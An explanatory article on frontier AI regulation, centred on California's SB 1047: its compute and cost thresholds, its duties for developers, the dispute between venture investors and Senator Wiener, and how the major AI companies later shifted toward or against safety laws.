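# Industry opposition to frontier AI regulation and the split among leading AI researchers

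## Frontier AI bills and the people who argue over them

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws, many still only proposed, for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its supporters want to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Since 2023, legislators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have drafted such rules. Venture capital firms and several large AI companies have fought many of them, and some of the scientists who founded the field have taken opposite sides. The best-known of these bills is California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

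### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Foundation models take a great deal of data and computation to build and can power many products, from chatbots to tools that write software. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave examples from March 2025 that included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o3. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of performance tests, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar twelve-month rule. By that standard, none of those four models still counts as frontier AI.

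A definition that keeps changing is awkward to write into a statute, because a company needs to know before it starts building a model whether the law will apply. Most lawmakers have therefore relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies.

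*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an AI processor, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in SB 1047, would take roughly 10,000 of these processors a year.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the most suitable measure available for an initial screening of models. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which can do more damage if people misuse them or if they malfunction. A developer can estimate compute before training begins and count it with little effort, and a cloud provider can check the result without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties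 above 10²⁶ operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk". Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, a pace that would close this tenfold gap in about twenty months.

Even its defenders would use training compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to measure how dangerous they are. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy and would rely on tests of the model itself to settle what safeguards a developer must adopt. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend it as an initial filter but put more emphasis on its defects. Better algorithms extract the same ability from less computation, so a threshold fixed in law soon becomes outdated, and it does not measure how many people use a model or for what. A newer problem is that a model can get better results by computing for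 longer when it answers a question, which training thresholds ignore. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design and perhaps 10²⁴ in another that reasons at length or samples many answers.

The alternatives also have problems. A threshold based on headcount could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a highly capable model, while catching big firms in other industries that are just trying out AI. Testing for dangerous abilities is closer to what worries legislators, but the results are available only after the model exists, which is too late to trigger any duty during training.

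### Rules for developers and rules for uses

A law based on a compute threshold, such as SB 1047, is developer-level regulation. It applies to whoever trains the model, regardless of how customers later use it. Application-level regulation applies to particular uses. Utah, for example, requires chatbots in a variety of settings to identify themselves as artificial. That duty falls on the business that offers the chatbot to the public, however much computation was used to train the model.

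Bills that regulate frontier models can coexist with bills that regulate uses of AI. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, noted that some states were considering bills on frontier models while others concentrated on uses such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Much of the dispute is over which kind to rely on more. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that opponents of SB 1047 complained that it regulated models when it should have regulated uses.

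### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the two chambers passed the final version on 28 and 29 August after months of amendment. Both sides have often argued about earlier drafts or summaries. The figures below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never took effect.

**Covered models.** Under the text both chambers passed, a model is covered only if its training uses more than 10²⁶ operations and that computation costs more than $100 million, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when training starts. Some press accounts, including The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, presented the cost and computation thresholds as alternatives.

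Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data, has a separate test. Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, creates a new covered model. The original developer's duties also extend to "covered model derivatives", which include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some versions with less fine-tuning. From January 2027 a state agency could change both computation thresholds, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar amounts would stay in the statute and rise with inflation.

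**Critical harm.** The California Legislature aimed the bill at four kinds of harm that a covered model or its derivative causes or "materially enables":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or supplies precise instructions for it;
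- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Harm does not count if it comes from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources, or if someone combines the model with other software and the model does not materially contribute to the harm.

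Before training a model, a developer must have protections in place against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and must be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. A full shutdown means stopping the training and every copy or derivative that the developer controls. This duty doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, once they are on other people's machines.

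The developer must also write a safety and security protocol that sets out protections against unreasonable risks of critical harm, how to test whether the model and its derivatives pose such risks, and the conditions for a shutdown. The protocol must be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer has followed it. Senior staff are responsible for compliance, and the developer reviews the protocol every year. The developer publishes a redacted copy, and the Attorney General can demand the full one.

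Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer must assess whether it could reasonably cause or enable a critical harm. The developer must also keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It is unlawful to release the model if an unreasonable risk remains.

**Audits and incident reports.** From 2026, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers must report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. An event counts as a safety incident if it demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm and involves theft or escape of a model's parameters, critical failure of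 its controls, unauthorized use to cause critical harm, or autonomous behavior that no user requested.

**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for it, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the safety rules or that a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This protection also applies to models below the thresholds and covers contractors and unpaid advisers who help assess or manage such risks. Companies must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

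**Penalties.** The Attorney General enforces the bill and can bring a civil suit. If a violation causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or creates an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty can be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that barely meets the cost test, those maximums are about $10 million and $30 million. A court can also award damages, including punitive damages, and order the developer to change its conduct. To judge whether a developer took reasonable care, the court may compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Contracts that shift liability for violations onto customers are void.

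The bill also requires operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who buy enough capacity to train a covered model. A state consortium would plan CalCompute, a public cloud meant to widen researchers' access to computing power.

### The main actors

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and Y Combinator is an incubator that funds and advises very young start-ups. Both campaigned publicly against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, and Wiener responded with a public letter accusing them of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements", according to Goldman.

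Four companies that build frontier models appear throughout the dispute. Meta, which owns Facebook, released its Llama models with open weights, and The Markup reported that users had downloaded them more than 300 million times by August 2024. Google develops the Gemini models and also sells cloud computing to other AI companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it.

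Among the scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have the closest shared history. They received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. According to Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), the three had known one another for more than thirty years. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, a research institute there. Hinton and Bengio backed SB 1047, while LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it.

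Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li sided with LeCun. Ng founded Google Brain, a deep learning research group, and has taught machine learning to a very large online audience. Li is a Stanford professor who led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection that helped start the deep learning boom, and was once chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. After the bill's defeat, Newsom chose her as one of three leaders of the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, supported SB 1047 alongside Hinton and Bengio.

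Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047 and its milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. He will take Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in January 2027. In early December he urged the incoming members to take strong action on AI within their first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*).

### Timeline

- **May 2023:** Sam Altman asks Congress to regulate AI.
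- **October 2023:** President Biden issues Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations.
- **1 August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **28–29 August 2024:** The California legislature passes SB 1047.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate strikes a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
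- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, the first US frontier AI safety law, by Goodwin (2025)'s account.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.
- **June 2026:** A bipartisan House draft proposes a three-year override of state laws, in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- **3 November 2026:** Wiener wins election to the US House of Representatives.
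- **4 December 2026:** Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills in Congress.

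## The venture capital case against regulating model developers

Venture investors opposed SB 1047 mostly because it placed duties on companies that build AI models. The investors thought the law should instead punish people who use models to do harm. They also feared that safety rules, even ones aimed at the largest companies, would raise costs for start-ups and leave the market to firms with big legal departments. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made this case at the greatest length, first against SB 1047 and since then against state AI laws in general.

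Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the moral argument in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He wrote that AI can save lives, so slowing it down causes deaths, and that deaths it would have prevented are a form of murder. He counted existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas that have turned society against technology. He is right that delay can cause deaths, but how much that counts against a particular law depends on how long the law would delay useful products, which he did not try to estimate.

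In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) base their argument on competition instead. They call bad government policy the biggest threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups. Large companies already have better-known brands, more customers and more money. They can also seek regulatory capture, persuading the government to adopt rules that protect them and that new firms cannot afford to follow. Andreessen and Horowitz write that this has produced monopolies and cartels in one market after another. They consider it a matter of national strength because they believe that American economic and military power depends on technology, and that start-ups lead in technology.

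In June 2024 Y Combinator sent California legislators a letter signed by about 140 start-ups. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes their argument that responsibility for misuse should fall on "those who abuse these tools" rather than on the companies that build them. They said that developers often cannot predict what others will do with a model, and that liability for unintended misuse would discourage investment in research. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists their other complaints, including that the bill's compute threshold would become arbitrary as the technology changed and that its shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source AI.

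The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade group, wrote on 6 August that California's AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020 (NVCA, 2024). It argued that compliance costs would drive some small teams to leave California because such costs affect them most, and that even a slight outflow would hurt a state budget that depends heavily on capital gains taxes. The association wanted uniform national rules and pointed to President Biden's executive order, which was then still in force.

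### An exchange of letters about a changing bill

Much of the argument over details took place in two letters. Wiener (2024) wrote to both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, and a16z (2024) replied on 2 August with a fourteen-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

The legislature kept amending the bill in the meantime, so some of a16z's objections were right about the earlier text but wrong about the amended one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis dated 18 June, describes a text close to the one a16z attacked. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, includes the later text, with the August amendments, in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

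### Which companies the bill would cover

Wiener wrote that SB 1047 did not apply to start-ups, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. a16z answered that several start-ups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. The bill had no exemption for young companies, so it could cover a well-funded start-up. But the amount a start-up had raised is a poor guide to whether the bill would cover it, because the bill counted only the cost of the computation used to train a single model, at cloud prices.

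a16z had a better point about fine-tuning. In the summer text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations created a new covered model, whatever the cost. Orrick (2024), a law firm, described the July version in the same way. Wiener's statement that only models costing over $100 million were covered was therefore wrong when he made it, though elsewhere in the same letter he mentioned the fine-tuning rule correctly. The August amendments added a cost test of $10 million.

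a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. That misread the bill. Its main duties fell on the "developer", which the Assembly committee's staff defined as whoever trained the model or fine-tuned it above the threshold. If a start-up made smaller changes, the original developer remained responsible for the result.

The letter's longest argument about thresholds was that they would soon cover many more models. a16z wrote that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, and that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But this was the wrong threshold, because the three models' figures are for total training computation, for which the bill's threshold was 10²⁶. The 3 × 10²⁵ threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already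 covered, and no model was covered in August 2024. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached 10²⁶, and the committee's staff estimated that the most advanced ones had used about a tenth of that.

The growth rate a16z cited in its letter is still a serious concern. Data from the research group Epoch AI showed training computation growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would grow to 1.2 × 10²⁶ within a year and pass the bill's compute threshold. If that threshold had been the only test, the bill would soon have covered far more models than intended.

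The $100 million test changes this because a model had to pass both tests. The effective threshold was therefore the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the amount of computation $100 million could buy. Suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million at the start, and that the price of computation halves every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, which a16z invoked in its letter. Ignoring inflation, the figures are as follows.

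| Years from start | Price of 10²⁶ operations | Effective threshold (operations) | Run that grows 4.1 times a year | Cost of that run | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | No |
| 1 | $71 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $87 million | No |
| 2 | $50 million | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $252 million | Yes |
| 3 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | $731 million | Yes |

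After one year the run has passed 10²⁶ operations but costs only $87 million, so the bill would not cover it. This result depends on the starting price. If 10²⁶ operations initially cost $130 million, the same run would cost $113 million and be covered. In either case, cheaper computation raises the effective threshold, whereas a16z thought Moore's law made it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of start-ups. Companies at the frontier would stay above the effective threshold because, in this example, their spending nearly triples every year. A company that kept its computing budget for each model below $100 million would never reach it.

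Until August, a16z's worry was justified for fine-tuning. On the same assumptions, fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ operations costs $30 million at first and $7.5 million after four years, and the bill's summer text would have covered it regardless of cost.

a16z also objected that a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, could change the thresholds from 2027 without any guardrails. According to the committee's staff, the division would have had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards. It could not touch the $100 million figure, which only the legislature could change.

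### Perjury and civil liability

The summer text required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause and how far their safety protocol might fail to prevent them. Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest prediction that turns out wrong does not qualify.

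a16z accepted that he was "generally correct" about the law but still expected the clause to do damage. Company officers would have to swear to very uncertain judgments about the size and likelihood of harms. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and the certificates would become useless to anyone who read them. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from a technology trade group, put the maximum sentence at four years. Y Combinator's claim was false, then, but the criminal penalty was real, and it is easy to see why it worried people who had no intention of lying. The August amendments replaced the certificate with a signed statement of compliance, without the perjury clause.

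Wiener argued that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. He wrote that SB 1047 added a much narrower liability, under which only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* makes the same point, listing conditions that must all hold before a developer pays damages. One condition is that a search engine or a weaker model could not have enabled the same harm.

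a16z replied that tort law reaches software developers less than Wiener suggested, because their contracts with customers usually rule out negligence claims for purely economic losses. That is little help in a case about mass casualties, which are not purely economic and mostly affect people who never signed a contract. But a16z was right that the bill created new liability. It added an annual audit, penalties of up to 30 percent of the cost of computation, and court orders to shut down or delete a model, all on top of existing law. Wiener was also wrong that a catastrophe had to come first, since even in June the Attorney General could act on an imminent threat to public safety.

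The letter also made the practical complaints that auditors had no agreed standards for measuring AI safety and that competitors might obtain confidential reports through a public records request. The final text exempts safety protocols and audit reports from California's public records law. It leaves the auditing standards to a state agency, which would have had until 2027 to write them, a year after the first audits were due.

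### Leaving California

a16z predicted that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of the state. It cited figures for 2023, when California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses, and job losses in San Francisco and San Jose. Apple and Meta, it added, had recently held AI products back from the European Union because of regulation. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) reported an analysis by Encina Advisors that expected substantial parts of California's AI industry to close or move away.

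This is weak evidence about a safety bill, because the job losses came before Wiener introduced SB 1047 and the article a16z cited on Apple was about a European competition law. Wiener recalled similar warnings about California's privacy law and noted that San Francisco had recovered despite predictions of its decline. Those examples are also inconclusive, because SB 1047 would have regulated different activities.

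Wiener mainly argued that developers would gain nothing by leaving California, since the bill applied to any developer doing business there. a16z pointed out that the bill had no clause saying this, and the final text has none either. Courts normally presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so a16z concluded that a developer could escape the bill by leaving. Wiener expected the bill to work like California's privacy law, which also covers companies based elsewhere. The wording supports a16z, though one more sentence could have extended the bill to developers outside the state. But if developers could escape the bill by leaving, it would have placed little burden on the rest of the country, which undermines a16z's claim that it was unconstitutional.

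### Vague terms and the "kill switch"

a16z criticized the bill's definition of artificial intelligence for relying on undefined words such as "outputs" and "influence", which might bring in ordinary software. Wiener had already answered a similar complaint from Y Combinator in July: the definition followed the one in Biden's executive order, and the thresholds would keep ordinary software out. He was right about that, since a program had to pass both thresholds before its developer had any duties.

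The phrase "reasonable assurance" was more open to criticism. The bill required developers to provide reasonable assurance that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its only explanation of the term was that it did not mean certainty. The August amendments substituted "reasonable care", a standard courts apply in negligence cases, and listed four factors for them to consider. Judges would still have had to decide what reasonable care means for a technology with few settled practices.

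NVCA also complained about vagueness, but it was quoting an old draft. It objected to a requirement to rule out any "hazardous capability", a term that appears in neither the committee's June summary nor the final text.

The "kill switch" was the requirement that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown. Wiener wrote that it applied only to models within the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. a16z replied that the text limited the requirement in this way for derivatives but not for covered models themselves. The definition in the Assembly committee's June summary supports a16z's reading. But an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a downloaded copy arguably fell outside the requirement, which gives Wiener some support too. The final text in AGORA resolves the question by adding the words "controlled by a developer".

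a16z made two further claims about shutdowns. One was that developers would have to build a shutdown into every model, because they cannot know before training whether the bill will cover it. In fact they can usually estimate computation and cost in advance, and must do so to buy enough of it. The other was that hackers could exploit a kill switch like a backdoor in encryption. That would be a danger if the bill had required a remote control inside the model, but a company can stop a model that runs on its own servers by turning off access to it.

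### Open models

a16z argued that SB 1047 favored companies that keep their models closed. It objected to a planned advisory committee on open-source AI, whose guidelines courts might treat as a standard of reasonable conduct, and it wrote that the bill gave open models no actual protection. Wiener had pointed to the limit on shutdowns, to the same advisory committee, and to a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the new regulator. a16z was closer to the truth. Those provisions gave open-source developers a voice, but no exemption. The final text keeps the board seat and drops the committee.

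The more serious problem for open models got little space in either letter. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't control what others do with them, yet the bill made it responsible for many modified versions. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that this was workable. Under the June text, the original developer was responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. Changing a model's behavior takes far less computation. The staff cited OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning begins to change behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (pieces of text), and compared this with leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens.

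The final text of SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety, but a company like Meta might still have decided that publishing its best models was too risky. Start-ups that relied on those models would then have suffered, even if they were far below the bill's thresholds themselves. This seems the most plausible way the bill could have hurt small companies.

### The Commerce Clause and existing criminal law

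The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not burden such commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. If a law treats in-state and out-of-state firms alike, courts apply a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and strike it down only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. a16z described SB 1047's burdens as tremendous and its benefits to California as essentially nil.

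Wiener's letter did not address this question. Independent lawyers who have since written about other state AI laws are mostly skeptical of the argument. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, despite its effects on farms in other states. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds little evidence that current state AI laws are unconstitutional and notes that online companies can now adapt their products state by state. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* agrees that the main state laws do not discriminate against outsiders, but leaves open a challenge based on excessive burden. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal memo from the start-up group American Innovators Network,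 accepts that effects in other states alone are not enough to invalidate a law.

a16z has since improved its argument. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, concede that the pork case narrowed the doctrine, though six of the nine justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test. Pig farmers had choices, they write: they could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. A small AI developer may have none of these, especially if it publishes open weights and cannot control where people use them. There is something to this. A company can turn off a chatbot feature in one state, but it trains a model once for every market, so it can't confine a duty that applies before training to California.

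The result would still depend on how large the burden is, and a16z has become less confident about that. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. They propose that legislatures publish estimates of both before passing AI laws. Ramaswamy had signed the 2024 letter, which offered no such estimate for SB 1047. Courts never considered that bill, but they may soon rule on the general question. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, partly on these grounds.

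Finally, a16z argued that SB 1047 was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker but do not require a developer to test whether its model would help one, or to protect the model from theft, as the bill would have. They also do not fit cases in which a model acts without a human decision behind it, one of the four kinds of harm the bill covered.

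### Objections to any rule for developers

The August amendments removed the perjury clause, clarified the shutdown requirement and added a cost test for fine-tuning. Another amendment could have tied the bill to business done in California. But several of the investors' arguments apply to any regulation of model developers, however well lawmakers draft it.

a16z wrote that American technology companies have succeeded because they can research and publish freely, with regulation starting only when a product reaches consumers. Even strict product liability begins with a sale, whereas SB 1047 imposed duties before training. But some of the harms the bill addressed can begin before any sale, for example if someone steals a model or if the model acts beyond its instructions during testing. A rule on uses comes too late in these cases, and also when a developer has published a model's parameters,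 because it cannot take them back.

The argument about misuse also applies beyond SB 1047. Chamber of Progress compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. The comparison is fair for a fraudulent email, since a criminal has many other ways to write one. It is less convincing for a model that gives help with a biological weapon that few other sources could provide. The bill tried to separate the two cases by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

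A third objection is that compliance costs hurt small companies more. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. But that law applies directly to small firms, while SB 1047 applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on computation for one model, or $10 million on fine-tuning. The regulatory capture argument also has a weakness, because Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, the bill that was supposed to protect them. Perault and Ramaswamy are more persuasive when they point out that laws often make developers assess a model's risks but not its benefits. A company that follows such a law may hold back a product that would have done much more good than harm.

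Investors also worry about China. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that regulating model development slows it down and puts American companies at a disadvantage. The size of the delay depends on what the law requires. Wiener said the large AI companies had already promised the White House that they would do the safety testing his bill required. If so, the delay should be small. In its letter, a16z doesn't address that point or estimate the delay.

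### What a16z now accepts

a16z does not oppose all AI regulation. In a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which it published in late 2025, the firm asks Congress to confirm that fraud, discrimination and consumer protection laws apply when someone uses AI. It supports extra protections for children. It also wants Congress to take the lead on rules for model development, while states police harmful uses within their borders, which would require overriding some state laws.

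The roadmap includes a national transparency standard for developers of base models, the general models on which others build products. They would disclose:

- who built the model;
- when they released it and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses and the kinds of input and output it handles;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or license.

Less powerful models would be exempt, and nobody would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights. This would regulate developers, but very lightly. Customers would learn what they are buying, but not whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities or what it had found.

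On catastrophic risk, a16z suggests that a federal technical office could test whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or can evade human control. This is a change from 2024, when it treated the same dangers mainly as a matter for criminal law. But the roadmap does not oblige developers to submit their models or to act on the results. On cyberattacks, a16z writes that AI lets people with few technical skills carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, yet also that it adds no net risk because defenders benefit too, which could only be true if defenders keep up. To strengthen defenders, the firm proposed a plan in November 2026 for a few hundred infrastructure operators and their shared suppliers, with company chiefs in charge, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators* (2026). The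 three frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would go much further than anything a16z has proposed. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would let the government block dangerous models.

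## How the large AI companies have opposed, amended and backed safety rules

Frontier AI companies have disagreed about safety laws from the start, and some have changed their positions. In summer 2024, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, Microsoft stayed neutral, and Anthropic asked for changes. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules, some stricter than anything in SB 1047, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against a coordinated slowdown.

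### Letters and lobbying on SB 1047

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that an Assembly committee had listed Google as opposed to the bill unless it was amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. Google's position left room for a deal, but Meta's complaints were harder to meet. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to Wiener that the bill would endanger open-source models and rely on standards that did not exist. Meta had more at stake than its rivals in the treatment of open-source models because it published the parameters of its best models.

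Microsoft and OpenAI mainly objected to a state making these rules. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). OpenAI took no public position until mid-August, when it said that serious AI risks were national security issues for the federal government. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then wrote to Wiener that the bill could slow progress and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision.

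Wiener himself said he would prefer one strong federal law, but there was no such law to wait for. Lovely pointed out at the time that the federal standards being prepared came from President Biden's executive order, which Republicans had promised to reverse. President Trump later reversed it.

Trade groups did much of the lobbying. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic each either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to groups that did, such as TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress. Membership is weak evidence of what a company wants, since members often disagree with their association. Anthropic, for example, belonged to TechNet while negotiating with Wiener over the terms on which it would support the bill.

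### Anthropic's amendments and the late supporters

In its first letter, in July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The bill let officials enforce safety duties before any harm had occurred, and Anthropic mainly asked him to replace this "broad pre-harm enforcement" with a "deterrence model". Each developer would write its own safety plan, and the state would not dictate what was in it. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe caused by its model if its plan had fallen short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe.

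The argument for this was that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so detailed rules could force companies into the wrong ones. A company that expected to pay for a disaster would have a reason to keep improving its safety plan. But deterrence is weakest for the worst disasters, because the damage from something like a mass-casualty attack could exceed everything a developer owns. A lawsuit afterwards also could not undo the deaths. Lovely reported that Wiener was positive about most of Anthropic's proposals but reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. A researcher at another leading company told Lovely that safety colleagues there seemed broadly supportive of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter".

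The August amendments gave Anthropic part of what it wanted by dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division and narrowing the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and still had concerns about some provisions. He stopped short of endorsing the bill, but no other leading developer had gone as far in supporting it.

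Five days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote on X that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. He said he had argued for more than twenty years that AI should be regulated like any other technology that might endanger the public.

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in favor of the bill. They thought the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that their employers could feasibly test for this. They were a small, self-selected share of the companies' staff, but they knew what testing involved, and several worked for companies that were telling legislators the bill went too far.

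### From SB 53 to mandatory national rules

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, mostly required large developers to publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the bill a positive step. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress opposed it, as they had SB 1047.

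The companies' milder reaction may be due more to the bill's content than to a change in their views, since SB 53 largely wrote into law what several of them already did. Amodei came to think such laws were too weak. In June 2026, he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had first sought transparency rules and wrote that these were "not enough".

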